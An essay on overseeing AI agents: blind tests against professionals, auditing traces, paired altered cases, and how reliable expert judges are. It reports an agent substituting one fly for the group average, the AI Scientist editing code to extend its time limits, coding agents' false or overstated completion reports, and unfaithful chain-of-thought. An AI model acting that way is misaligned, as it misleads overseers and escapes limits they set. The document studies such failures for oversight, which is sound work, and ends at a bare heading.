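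### Fluency without the ability to do the work

Even a perfect score in the imitation game shows only that someone is fluent in a field's language, not that they can do its work. Collins could pass for a gravitational-wave physicist, but as American Scientist points out, he couldn't perform the experiments or work through the mathematics.

Physics World's *Spot the physicist* objects to the ban on mathematical questions, since one calculation would have given Collins away. Collins and Evans defended the ban by saying that physicists don't do mathematics in meetings or when refereeing papers, but an experimental gravitational-wave physicist told the reviewer that mathematics was central to his work. The reviewer also thought a physicist from another field would make a better referee than a sociologist who could pass the test. I think that is right for papers that depend on a calculation, but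 the sociologist might better understand why specialists would care about the result.

This limit is especially serious for language models. They are trained on enormous amounts of human writing, so we should expect them to become fluent in a trade's language before they can reliably do its work.

An agent can also fail a blind test for reasons unrelated to its ability to do the job. A judge could identify it by asking about its PhD supervisor or sore fingers from climbing, since it has had neither, but it might still be able to analyse detector data or plan a safe route up a cliff. An overseer who wants to know whether an agent can do a job should therefore have practitioners judge the finished work as well as the conversation.

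### Comparing finished work

OpenAI's GDPval, published in September 2025, is a large test of this kind. It covers 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and accountants. Experienced professionals based the tasks on their own work and supplied a finished version of each, which took them about seven hours on average. Other professionals from the same occupation then compared the human version with a model's, without knowing which was which, and said which was better or whether they were equally good. These graders could prefer one version for reasons they had never written in a rubric.

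When GDPval came out, the best model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, whose work graders rated as good as the professional's or better in 47.6 percent of comparisons. In December 2025, OpenAI reported 70.9 percent for GPT-5.2. These figures count ties in the model's favour, so a model evenly matched with the professionals would score above 50 percent if there were any ties. If 10 percent of comparisons were ties and each side won half of the rest, the model would score 55 percent.

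The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published in October 2025, produced very different results. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers had done for pay, such as product animations, architectural plans and video games. The freelancers took nearly 29 hours per project on average. Evaluators compare an agent's version with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The best agent at the time, Manus, succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects.

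Much stronger systems have appeared since, so neither benchmark's early results show what agents can do now. But the gap between those results, 47.6 percent and 2.5 percent within about a month, is still informative. The Remote Labor Index required many kinds of files that models handled badly, including video and 3D designs. Its projects were also longer, and one bad part can make a whole project unacceptable. If a project has ten parts and an agent does each well enough 80 percent of the time, all ten will be good enough only about 11 percent of the time.

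The two benchmarks also apply different standards. A professional judging for GDPval may prefer the agent's report even if she would have sent both back, whereas the Remote Labor Index requires work that a client would be willing to use. Many of the failures in the Remote Labor Index were obvious, such as corrupt files or missing pieces, so its low score is not mainly a measure of tacit standards. GDPval's judges needed trained judgment more, because they were often comparing two complete and professional-looking documents.

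Companies can't determine from either benchmark whether to trust an agent with their own work. An agent with a high average score might be excellent at summarising a law firm's contracts but poor at deciding when a client can end one.

### Designing a test for one agent

To test whether an agent can write memos about ending contracts, the firm could collect 100 or more real questions and have both the agent and a lawyer answer each one. Practising lawyers would then read each pair of memos.

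The firm should first ask the judges whether they would sign each memo, then which one they prefer and why, and finally which one the agent wrote. The last question is mainly a check that the test was blind, since an agent's memos could be easy to identify because they are better than a lawyer's. The firm also needs the verdicts on the lawyers' memos as a baseline, because practitioners reject some human work too, as METR's maintainers did.

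The judges should currently do this kind of work, and they shouldn't have written any of the memos or helped to build the agent. The firm also has to check that they can recognise bad work. It could mix in some memos that look professional but omit something important, such as the fact that the client kept ordering after the breach. If *H* is the share of sound memos that a judge would sign and *F* is the share of these flawed ones, then *d′*, calculated from *H* and *F*, measures how well she tells them apart. A judge with a *d′* near zero can't give the agent a meaningful pass.

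Other practising lawyers should choose the questions, preferably in groups of two or three. Evans and colleagues found that pretenders did worse when teams, rather than individuals, wrote the questions and the genuine answers. The researchers had expected group members to weed out each other's weak questions, though the teams' genuine answers may also have been less eccentric. The lawyers should ask for reasons and keep the questions from the agent's developers. They should also be able to ask each writer a follow-up question, since a memo's author may have a good explanation for an apparent gap.

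Blind tests with few trials easily miss real differences. In *Who are you?* (2026), interrogators tried to tell a particular person from an impersonator, and they were right in 17 of 30 games. The 95 percent confidence interval for their accuracy runs from 39 to 73 percent, so the result is consistent with guessing but also with a real ability to tell the two apart. If that ability were modest (a *d′* of 0.5), a 30-game test would detect it only about three times in ten.

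The next table shows roughly how many independent judgments are needed for an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. We assume that judges have no bias when they read one memo at a time.

| *d′* | Right, one memo at a time | Memos needed | Right, in pairs | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 55% | 790 | 57% | 400 |
| 0.5 | 60% | 200 | 64% | 100 |
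| 1 | 69% | 50 | 76% | 27 |

The firm will need more pairs than this if each lawyer judges many of them, because a lawyer who is good at spotting differences will tend to do well on all her pairs. With *m* pairs per lawyer and a correlation of *ρ* between her results, the number of pairs needed grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. If each lawyer judges 20 pairs and the correlation is 0.05, the factor is 1.95. Detecting a *d′* of 0.5 would then take nearly 200 pairs and about ten lawyers. At an hour per pair, such a test is practical before giving an agent thousands of memos to write, but not for checking each memo.

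If the lawyers can't tell the memos apart, the firm should also be careful about concluding that there is no difference. If they judge 50 of 100 independent pairs correctly, their true success rate could still be as high as 60 percent, which corresponds to a *d′* of about 0.35. A small difference can also emerge in later tests. Collins's early games on gender, in the late 1980s, were too noisy to be much use, but Collins and Evans report that in a more sophisticated version both men and women identified pretenders more often than chance would explain. Cardiff University's *The Imitation Game* (2016) describes a plan for many repeat runs in one city, to find a sample size at which the ratios would stay fairly stable.

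The most likely problem with a blind test is that lawyers recognise the agent's style. They may notice recurring phrases, neat headings or the length of its memos, and then judge the work by their opinion of AI. To make the agent harder to recognise, the firm can set a word limit, put every memo into the same format and deliver all follow-up answers after the same delay. It shouldn't rewrite the memos, because an editor might fix a muddled argument or remove a caveat that a sound argument depended on.

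As a check, the firm can have some non-lawyers guess which memos the agent wrote. If they do as well as the lawyers, both groups are probably going by style. If only the lawyers can tell, the memos probably differ in some way that takes legal training to see, and the lawyers' reasons may help the firm identify the difference.

The comparison also has to be fair. The agent will look better than it is if the lawyer rushes a memo because it is only for a test. The same will happen if the firm has the agent write five memos and enters the best one, unless the firm plans to pay someone to choose among five every time it uses the agent.

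## Checking how the work was done and whether it changes with the case

Lawyers in a blind test see only the finished memos, and work can be right by luck, like a good move by Ryle's drunk chess player. An overseer can guard against this by looking at how the agent did the work. She can also change the case so that a competent worker would do something different, and see whether the agent's work changes too.

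### One fly standing in for the group

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes fieldwork at a computational biology laboratory that was testing AI agents, including Claude Code and Codex, on ordinary laboratory tasks. The team wrote the tasks, ran the agents and examined their outputs and traces. A trace is the record of an agent's steps, including its tool calls, intermediate files and messages.

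One task used videos of fruit flies near a small LED light that turned on and off. Tracking software had estimated each fly's forward speed in every frame, and the agent had to compare the flies' speeds with the light on and off. Its answers fell within the benchmark's tolerance, so the scientists at first thought it had succeeded. But the trace showed that the agent had never averaged each fly's speeds. It had picked one fly with a lot of tracking data and, in effect, used that fly's data for all the others. By chance, this fly's speeds were close to the true average. The lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, described the result as "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

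Here is an example, with invented numbers, of what can go wrong. There are four flies, with speeds in millimetres per second, and the benchmark accepts any answer within 1 of the true value.

| | Light on | Light off | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly A | 20 | 8 | 12 |
| Fly B | 14 | 10 | 4 |
| Fly C | 8 | 12 | −4 |
| Fly D | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| True group average | 14.25 | 9.75 | 4.5 |
| Agent's answer, using only fly B | 14 | 10 | 4 |

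The agent passes on all three numbers, but it would have failed if it had picked any other fly. Its shortcut also hides how differently the real flies reacted to the light. One of them slowed down. With only four flies that vary this much, the average difference of 4.5 has a standard error of about 3.3, so it could easily be due to chance. The agent's four copies of fly B all speed up by exactly 4, which makes the effect look perfectly consistent.

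The laboratory's norm was "compute per fly, then average". It can be written down in five words, so in Collins's terms it is relational knowledge, and the team could have put it in the prompt. But the team disagreed about how much of the method to include. A minimal prompt gave the agent the goal, the data and the desired output. A maximal prompt added intermediate steps, file conventions and ready-made functions for reading the data. Rachel, who supervised the project, worried that a maximal prompt would "smuggle a solution" into the task, so that the agent only had to assemble it.

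This worry makes sense for a benchmark, which is meant to show what the agent can do by itself. An overseer who just wants a correct analysis has no reason to hold back a norm she can state. But she will not think of everything, and Passi and Singh point out that other scientists shouldn't have to spell out every detail before an agent is useful. The minimal-prompt test is therefore useful to her too, because it shows which norms the agent follows when nobody mentions them.

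### What a quick check can miss

For another task, the agent had to label each moment of a fly's leg movement as "stance" (leg on the ground) or "swing" (leg in the air). Ryo first looked at a plot of the positions of the left and right front leg tips over a couple of seconds. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so one line should rise as the other falls. If they don't follow this pattern, something is wrong with the data, and he doesn't need to look at the labels.

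To turn positions into labels, the agent calculates the leg's speed and smooths the jagged signal. It can then label the leg as swinging whenever its speed is above a cutoff of 20. It also has to exclude the times when the fly isn't walking, because a fly moves its legs when grooming itself too. A second file shows when the fly is walking, and it must line up with the first.

Ryo described an error that can pass all of these checks. The programming language Python numbers the first item in a list 0, while MATLAB numbers it 1. An agent that moves data between them without allowing for this can shift every label by one frame. The code still runs, the legs still alternate and the plots still look plausible.

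If each step takes 15 frames, with the leg on the ground for 10 and in the air for 5, a one-frame shift mislabels 2 of the 15, or about 13 percent. The leg still appears to spend exactly a third of its time in the air, so checking that fraction would miss the error. But the error could matter a lot to someone studying whether a leg lifts just before or just after the light comes on. One way to catch it would be to run the agent's program on an artificial recording in which the leg lifts at a known frame.

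Ryo's plot is still a good check, because it takes seconds and anyone who knows how flies walk can read it. An overseer could ask practitioners in any trade for checks like this, but she should also ask what kinds of mistake each one would miss.

### Reading what the agent did

Passi and Singh argue that effective oversight has four conditions:

- **Knowledge** of what the agent can do, how it works and how it tends to fail.
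- **Observation** of its outputs, intermediate steps and assumptions, in a form the overseer can interpret.
- **Control** over its tools, data and permitted actions.
- **Intervention** in time to correct a failure.

Builders of the observed systems tended to emphasise intervention and neglect knowledge and observation. A pause button is easier to add than a clear account of what the agent has done, but the button doesn't help much if the user can't tell when to press it.

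They also describe three oversight practices. An overseer can steer an agent before it starts by setting its limits and explaining the task, monitor it as it works, or audit it afterwards, as the laboratory did with the flies. Steering requires her to anticipate failures, and it doesn't work if the agent can change its own limits. When Sakana AI tested its AI Scientist, a system for automating research, some experiments ran over their time limit. The system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. Monitoring is harder still, because the overseer has to interpret the work while the agent is changing its plans.

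An audit avoids that time pressure, but the auditor may have far too much to read. Passi and Singh cite a study in which researchers asked Magentic-One, a team of five agents, which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words. At 240 words a minute, reading them would take half an hour, longer than many people would need to find the answer themselves.

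Better displays don't necessarily solve this. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) cites three user studies in which Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that people had trouble checking work against basic traces. An interface designed to help them find errors improved their confidence more than their accuracy.

Passi and Singh's framework is plausible, but their cases can't show how much each condition helps. To measure that, someone would have to compare overseers who have better records or more control with overseers who don't, and count the errors each group catches. Their examples also come from people who were looking for flaws in agents and had the time and training to do so, whereas a scientist with a deadline might have accepted the fly results.

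### Why an agent's summary is not enough

Most people who don't read the trace rely on the agent's own summary. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared summaries with traces from 5,851 real sessions of developers using coding agents. The summaries mentioned only about one action in eleven. A language model given only the summary could recover roughly a fifth of the actions, by type.

These figures aren't alarming in themselves, because a summary that listed every action would be useless. It is more worrying that as an agent departed further from its stated plan, its summary tended to resemble the plan more than what it had done. If an agent planned to average each fly's speed but used only one fly, such a summary could hide the step the overseer needed to know about.

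Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37 percent of 435 work reports by coding agents. They also analysed 339 claims that agents had retracted or corrected after users challenged them, and 69 percent overstated how well the task had gone. In one example, an agent said it had fixed a database so that the necessary tables would exist. It had changed the code, but its new routine threw away every command for creating a table because each one began with a comment.

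These figures don't show that agents lie, because Yang and colleagues count a claim as unfaithful if the records don't support it, even if it might be true. *MCAIR* (2026) similarly treats false completion reports as mismatches between report and trace rather than as evidence of intentional deception. Whatever the cause, an overseer who accepts a false completion report is left with unfinished work, such as a database without tables.

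She could have another model compare the report with the trace. Yang and colleagues built a checker for this using GPT-6 Astra and gave it their list of common kinds of false claim. Its F1 score, averaged over faithful and unfaithful reports, was 93 percent, about 13 points higher than when they simply asked the same model to find unfaithful claims. But the choice of checker matters. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to judge whether traces supported agents' claims. In a sample of 99 claims, the model accepted 66 while a human reader accepted only 36, so they drew no conclusions from its verdicts.

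Even a perfect checker of this kind would only show that the report is accurate. If the agent had written "I used one fly to represent the group", its report would have been accurate, but its method would still have been wrong. But a biologist reading that sentence would have noticed the problem immediately.

### How far to trust a model's stated reasoning

Many models also write out their reasoning, called chain-of-thought, before they answer. Reviewers can read it to see how the work was done, but Passi and Singh warn that these explanations can be incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect.

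Anthropic researchers tested this in 2025 by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. When a model changed its answer to match the hint, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did about 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's about 39 percent. Both models are now old, but *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) reports a related problem in more recent ones. When a model gave opposite answers to the same question under different conditions, its step-by-step reasoning usually stayed very similar, and only the final attribution changed. GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning clearly changed along with its answer. An overseer can't learn much about why a model chose an answer if almost the same reasoning can come before the opposite answer.

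The reasoning can still be useful. In Epoch AI's experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol left the problem with the repeated runs out of its write-up, but the problem was visible in its reasoning. An overseer should follow up anything suspicious in the reasoning, but she shouldn't take a lack of suspicious remarks as evidence that the work is sound. The trace is better evidence, because the software that runs the agent records its tool calls as they happen. For example, an overseer can check whether the agent averaged every fly by looking at the code it ran.

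### When an unfamiliar method is valid

Someone who inspects an agent's method may reject it just because it isn't how people normally do the job. Ryo liked the cutoff for leg speed because he could see it on the screen, but he said the benchmark shouldn't require it. A trained classifier that also used the fly's posture and neighbouring frames could be equally valid. He only needed to know that the agent was applying its method to the right signal and frames, after the right preparation.

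A checklist this flexible is hard to write. *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems* (Gritta, Paul and colleagues, 2026) scored agents on whether they followed recommended steps in 20 research tasks. One task was to add up the points that Formula 1 drivers over 28 had scored in a particular race. The agent running on GPT-4.1 got the right answer but lost marks for adding the scores itself instead of using a code tool. The agent running on GPT-4.1-mini followed the steps more closely, scoring 97 out of 100 to GPT-4.1's 84, but got the answer wrong.

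The small study used models from 2025, but the difficulty doesn't depend on the model. A list of approved steps is another explicit metric, so Goodhart's law applies to it too. Gritta and colleagues argue that skipping steps can be unacceptable in critical work even if the answer is right. That is sometimes true, for example when a court or a regulator must be able to follow the working. But skipping a step can also be fine, as when a model that can reliably add five small numbers doesn't use a calculator.

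A more useful test is whether the method would still work if the facts were different. The classifier would pass if someone had trained and tested it properly, but the proxy fly would fail. In the invented example, suppose fly C had sped up by 30 instead of slowing down by 4. The true average difference would rise from 4.5 to 13, but the agent's answer would stay at 4. An overseer could discover this by changing fly C's data and rerunning the agent, without reading the trace.

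### Changing the case

The same idea applies to work that doesn't involve data. Skilled people adjust what they do to the circumstances, as everyone does when greeting people. If an agent has learned only what people usually do, it will do well in ordinary cases but do the same thing when the circumstances change. An overseer can't tell this agent from a competent one by checking a single ordinary case, but can by comparing its work on two cases that differ in one fact that would change what a competent worker does.

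The agent should get credit only if it handles both cases in a pair correctly. Suppose an agent gives the usual answer unless it notices the changed fact, which it does in one pair out of five. It will be right in all of the ordinary cases and 20 percent of the altered ones. Scoring each case separately would give it 60 percent. Scoring by pair would give it 20 percent, which better describes how well it responds to the fact.

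The test needs both ordinary and altered cases because an agent can also report problems that don't exist. An agent that warned of a hidden problem in every file would do very well on the altered cases but be wrong about all the ordinary ones.

### Plots that contradict expectations

Data analysis has one of the best records of how newer models handle altered cases. Couch and Altman (2026), in *LLMs are getting much better at interpreting counterintuitive plots*, report results from bluffbench, a test in which a model plots data and describes what it sees. For the hardest cases, they secretly alter a famous dataset so that, for instance, more powerful cars travel more miles per gallon instead of fewer. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 described about 73 percent of these plots correctly. The best score by a model from March 2025 was 9 percent.

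*When plotting, LLMs see what they expect to see* (Couch and Altman, 2025) describes the original experiment, in which the models did far worse on altered data than on data with meaningless column names. So they could read most plots, but they tended to report the pattern they expected. GPT-5 reported a "clear negative association" between power and fuel economy in the altered car data, according to *AI and machine learning* by Posit, the software company that runs the test. Letting the models think for longer or write themselves a private memo had little effect. When Couch and Altman began a model's answer with the correct description, the model went on to contradict it.

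The improvement since then is large, but Couch and Altman interpret it cautiously. The test is now public, so newer models may have seen it in training or may recognise that they are being tested. The task is also much simpler than real work, where an agent might make a plot hundreds of messages into a conversation. In July 2026, Posit (2026) reported that models tested on a successor, bluffbench2, mostly missed artefacts in the data and still lagged behind human data scientists.

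### Goats after the apocalypse

Collins and Thorne tried something similar with the Monty Hall problem. In this puzzle, a game show hides a car in one of three boxes and a goat in each of the other two. A contestant picks box A. The host, who knows where the car is, opens box C to reveal a goat and offers to let the contestant switch to box B. Switching raises the chance of winning the car from one in three to two in three.

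In 2023 Colin Fraser asked ChatGPT about a variant in which the boxes had glass doors. It still recommended switching, although the contestant could have seen the car. Later versions of ChatGPT got this right, so in April 2025 Collins and Thorne invented a new variant, in which the few survivors of an apocalypse play the game. All 20 models they asked gave the usual advice to switch. Several answers mentioned the apocalypse, but only as irrelevant to the logic or the maths.

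By contrast, all ten people whose replies Collins and Thorne used considered that a survivor might prefer a goat, which provides milk and meat, to a car. A contestant who wants a goat should stay with box A, which has a two in three chance of containing one. One person wanted to switch to box C, which definitely contained a goat.

The alteration is clever because it changes what the contestant wants without changing the probabilities. However, the comparison favoured the people. Collins and Thorne had first explained the standard puzzle and its solution to them, which may have made it obvious that the apocalypse was there for a reason. They also left out four of the 14 replies, two of them for giving no explanation. Some of the people who spotted the twist got the probabilities wrong. The experiment shows that the models missed a consideration that occurred to many people, but the difference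 was probably smaller than 20 to 0 against 10 to 0 suggests.

Collins and Thorne predicted that models would handle this puzzle differently within a year or two if their paper was published and discussed. Models fail on new problems, people write about the failures, and the next models learn from that writing or from corrections that developers add. Collins and Thorne therefore thought the change would not mean that models had become better at reasoning.

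This explanation is hard to test with one puzzle, since a model that solves it later could have learned either the answer or a more general skill. Collins and Thorne's paper contains some evidence for a general skill. After ChatGPT had learned to deal with the glass doors, Collins tried a version in which the doors were opaque but the goats had defecated on their way into the boxes. ChatGPT handled this "perfectly", and Collins and Thorne say it is still unclear how. A better test would be to write many new variations, publish half of them and compare how later models do on the two halves. If models improved equally on both, discussion of the published puzzles couldn't explain the improvement.

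### Explaining a standard and applying it

An overseer might instead ask the agent to explain the standard. If the agent can correctly say when a party loses the right to end a contract, it seems reasonable to expect it to notice when a client has lost that right.

Recent results suggest that this is unsafe. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) compares how well models recognise what a character knows with how well they use it to predict or judge the character's behaviour. On one benchmark, a Llama model recognised the mental state 99.4 percent of the time but answered only 27.5 percent of the prediction and judgement questions correctly. The gap on that benchmark ranged from 21 to 72 percentage points. It was much smaller on a second benchmark, and on a third, one model did slightly better at a task that required applying the knowledge. The gap depends heavily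 on the task, so an overseer can't assume that a result from one kind of work holds for another.

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, had found the same pattern in older models. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, and then wrote lines that didn't rhyme. When the researchers asked, it recognised that the lines didn't rhyme.

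They tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94 percent of the time. When a model had given a correct definition, it still failed 40 percent of the time at producing an example and 40 percent of the time at editing one. It was also wrong about 28 percent of the time when it had to say whether something was an example of the concept, where guessing would be wrong half the time. (Mancoridis and colleagues report this last figure as 0.55, because they doubled it so that guessing would score 1.)

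They conclude that tests designed for people may not be valid for models. They argue that a person who can define a haiku can normally write one, so a definition is good evidence of understanding in people but not in models. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disputes the part about people, because students memorise definitions they can't apply and the study included no people for comparison. Ryle's chess player, who knew every maxim and still played stupidly, is a similar case. The objection is fair, but it doesn't help an overseer who relies on explanations, because if people can also explain what they can't do, she has a reason to test application in both people and models.

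Mancoridis and colleagues also had each model produce an example, or a deliberate non-example, of a concept and then judge it in a separate conversation. GPT-4o's judgment contradicted its earlier answer about a third of the time, compared with less than 2 percent for o3-mini, which reasons before it answers. An overseer could try this with any piece of work, even in a trade she knows nothing about. If the agent rejects its own memo in a new conversation, something is wrong, but acceptance tells her much less because the agent may have missed the same problem both times.

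### Building a set of cases for a lawyer's work

The memo about ending a supply contract is a good subject for paired cases. The overseer could first ask a commercial lawyer about a real file, as in the critical decision method, and especially about what would have changed her advice. She might mention the orders the company placed after the breach. They could then use this detail to build four versions of the same file.

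| What happened to the orders | What a competent memo should say |
|---|---|
| The company stopped ordering when it learned of the breach. | It can probably end the contract, if the breach is serious enough. |
| It learned of the breach and kept ordering for two months. | It may have lost the right to end the contract for this breach. |
| It kept ordering for two months after the breach, but didn't yet know about it. | These orders probably did not cost it the right. |
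| It knew and kept ordering, but told the supplier each time that it was reserving its rights. | The risk is lower, but the memo should discuss whether the reservation was enough. |

The first two files form the basic pair. The third tests whether the agent has just learned to give a warning whenever a file contains later orders. It has the same two months of orders as the second, but the company did not know about the breach, which changes what the orders mean in law. The fourth tests whether the agent can handle a case where the answer is less clear.

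The orders should be in an ordinary place, such as a spreadsheet of purchases, and not in the instructions, where the agent could tell that they were important. The files should otherwise match in length and wording. The agent should see each file in a separate session, because comparing them would reveal the answer. Several lawyers should also work through the files without knowing what has changed, because if they don't agree that the advice should differ, the pair is only testing one lawyer's opinion.

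The agent also needs to be run on each file more than once, because it may notice the orders on one run and miss them on the next. One pair covers only one point of law, so the overseer would want pairs about notice periods, missing signatures, old versions of the contract and so on. Even if the agent handled 20 different pairs correctly, its true failure rate on pairs like these could be as high as 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

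This method is very useful to an overseer who isn't a lawyer. Once lawyers have agreed on the answers, the purchasing manager can tell for herself whether the agent's advice changed when it should have. The lawyers have in effect turned a small part of their judgment into an explicit metric. But they can do this only for facts they thought of, and the manager still can't tell whether a memo is good in other ways.

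### Why the pairs wear out

Because a pair is an explicit metric, an agent can also learn to pass it without having the judgment it is meant to test. This could happen if someone publishes the files, if developers train a model on them, or if the agent keeps a memory of earlier sessions. The agent might then learn to warn when a termination file contains a spreadsheet of purchases, but miss the same problem when the company has shown in another way that it wants the contract to continue, such as by agreeing to new delivery dates.

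Keeping the pairs secret helps, but every use of a pair carries some risk of exposing it, especially if the agent runs on the developer's computers. The overseer can also regularly replace pairs with new ones from recent files. She should keep using a few old pairs for comparison. If an agent handles 90 percent of the old pairs but only 60 percent of new ones that lawyers find equally hard, much of its apparent skill probably comes from having seen the old cases before.

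To make a new pair, the lawyers have to find a different fact that would change their advice. If they only change the names and dates in an old pair, the agent could recognise the test. The best source is their recent work, particularly files where a colleague's first draft missed something. They will run out of such files more slowly if they still write some of the drafts themselves.

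## How far expert judges, and models trained on their verdicts, can be relied on

Blind tests and paired cases both depend on practitioners to say which work is good. But a practitioner who can't explain a verdict may not have a good reason for it. Her feel for quality could be noise (random variation between judgments) or a prejudice that her whole trade shares. These need different checks, because noise makes judges disagree with one another and with their own earlier verdicts, while a shared prejudice makes them agree.

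### Clinicians and equations

Some of the best evidence for this doubt comes from predictions that researchers could later check. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared forecasts by people, mostly clinical psychologists, with forecasts by simple statistical formulas, for outcomes such as academic success and violence. The formulas were more accurate in almost every case, even though they used only part of the information the clinicians had (Kahneman and Klein, 2009, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*).

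*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) later combined 136 such studies, mostly from psychology and medicine. The formulas did better in 63, the clinicians did better in 8, and the two did about equally well in 65. On average, the formulas were about 10 percent more accurate.

These results are about how people combine information, so clinicians may still notice useful things. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl (1996) define the clinical method as thinking the data over informally, sometimes with colleagues, and the mechanical method as following a fixed procedure such as an equation. The data can include an interviewer's ratings, so an equation can use a clinician's impressions too.

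The clinicians erred partly because they were inconsistent. In a 1970 study, Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians judge from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He fitted a formula to each clinician's verdicts, estimating how much weight the clinician gave to each of 11 scales, then compared the clinician with the formula on new cases. The formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated.

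This is good news for anyone who trains a model on human verdicts. Suppose a clinician's verdicts have a correlation of 0.4 with the truth, and her formula's predictions have a correlation of 0.8 with her verdicts. If everything the formula misses is noise, its own correlation with the truth is

*0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5*

A model can judge better than the person it learned from, but it loses any unwritten insight it fails to capture. A formula based on a clinician's judgments also keeps any prejudice she had and applies it more consistently than she did. Kahneman and Klein credit lending formulas with making fairer decisions than loan officers did, but a lender can check a formula against whether borrowers repaid. A formula that only imitated the officers' past approvals could have copied their prejudices.

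Meehl's remedy isn't available for much of this work, because nobody can fit or test a formula without a measurable outcome. For example, no later event shows that an essay was good the way a default shows that a loan was bad. Meehl's results are still a reason not to accept a judgment just because an experienced person is sure of it.

### When intuition deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career showing that intuitive judgments are often wrong, and Gary Klein had spent much of his studying people like the fire lieutenant who got his crew out in time. They expected to disagree but found that they mostly didn't. In their view, people develop skilled intuition only if two conditions hold:

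1. The environment is regular enough to provide reliable cues, whether or not anyone can name them.
2. People have a good opportunity to learn those cues, through long practice and quick, clear feedback.

Some nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive. At first they couldn't say how. Researchers asked them about particular incidents and found that the nurses used a range of cues. Some of these were not yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. In this case, blood tests could show that the tacit standard was real.

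The first five rows of this table follow Kahneman and Klein's examples. The others apply their conditions to trades from earlier sections.

| Judgment | Reliable cues? | Chance to learn them? |
|---|---|---|
| Fire commander: will this building collapse? | Yes | Yes, over many fires |
| Neonatal nurse: is this baby infected? | Yes | Yes, tests soon show |
| Poker player: is this a good bet? | Yes, though luck affects each hand | Yes, over many hands |
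| Trader: will this share price rise? | Almost none | Plenty of feedback, but little to learn |
| Political expert: what will happen in 15 years? | Almost none | Slow and sparse |
| Photocopier technician: what is wrong? | Yes | Yes, the machine works or it doesn't |
| Radiologist: is this cancer? | Yes | Partly, since many patients never come back |
| Lawyer: can this client end the contract? | Fairly reliable | Limited, since few memos get tested in court |
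| Funding panel: which project will do best? | Unclear | Very little, and none about rejected projects |

The same person can be skilled at one task and much less skilled at another. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and consider it the rule. Auditors, for instance, may be good at checking accounts receivable but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. An overseer should ask whether a lawyer has had feedback on the kind of memo she is judging, and not only how long she has practised law.

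The lawyer's confidence doesn't show whether their judgment is reliable. People feel confident when the information they have fits together, even if it is flimsy, and a mistaken intuition feels the same as a correct one.

Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein describe an early 20th-century physician who often sensed that patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands between patients, he gave them the disease. Journal editors may face a milder version of this problem. A paper gets more attention partly because it appeared in a famous journal, and the editor may take that attention as proof that she chose well.

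For many tacit standards, the only feedback is what other practitioners think. A young historian whose colleagues check her marking can become very good at predicting their verdicts. Such feedback satisfies both conditions, but only for judging what historians would accept. If the whole profession undervalues some kind of essay, she will learn to undervalue it too.

### Measuring a judge without an answer key

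Two things can be measured even where nobody knows the right answers. A good judge has to give different verdicts on cases that differ, and similar verdicts when she sees the same case twice. The Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau ratio, named after a statistician and two psychologists, divides the first by the second:

*CWS = variation between cases / variation within cases*

Suppose three lawyers each score four memos from 0 to 10, then score them again a few months later without recognising them. For *n* cases read twice, the variation between cases is 2 × Σ(case average − overall average)² / (*n* − 1), and the variation within cases is Σ(first score − second score)² / (2*n*).

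| | First lawyer | Second lawyer | Third lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memo 1 | 9, 8 | 9, 5 | 2, 2 |
| Memo 2 | 6, 7 | 4, 8 | 8, 9 |
| Memo 3 | 4, 3 | 6, 2 | 4, 4 |
| Memo 4 | 1, 2 | 1, 5 | 5, 6 |
| Variation between cases | 19.3 | 6.7 | 15 |
| Variation within cases | 0.5 | 8 | 0.25 |
| CWS ratio | 39 | 0.8 | 60 |

Someone who scored at random would typically get a ratio of around 1, so the overseer can learn almost nothing from the second lawyer's scores. A low ratio is therefore a good reason to distrust a judge. The third lawyer has the best ratio, but a high ratio isn't enough reason to trust her. She could be extremely consistent and still wrong if, for example, she simply gave longer memos higher scores.

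The ratio does track skill to some extent. In an experiment with 12 experienced golfers, researchers calculated it from how far each putt travelled, without using the distance to the target. The golfers' ranking by this ratio still had a correlation of 0.68 with their ranking by accuracy.

An AI judge can get a misleadingly high ratio. Some models give the same score to the same text every time, which makes the variation within cases zero and the ratio infinite. A fairer test would reword or reformat the memo between readings in ways a lawyer would consider irrelevant.

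The same approach can expose some of a judge's prejudices. An overseer tests an agent by changing a fact that should matter and seeing whether the work changes. She can also change a detail that shouldn't matter, such as the memo's length or its author's name, and see whether a judge's verdict stays the same. This would expose the third lawyer's prejudice. But someone has to suspect the prejudice first, and practitioners who share it may insist that the detail does matter.

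### How much reviewers agree

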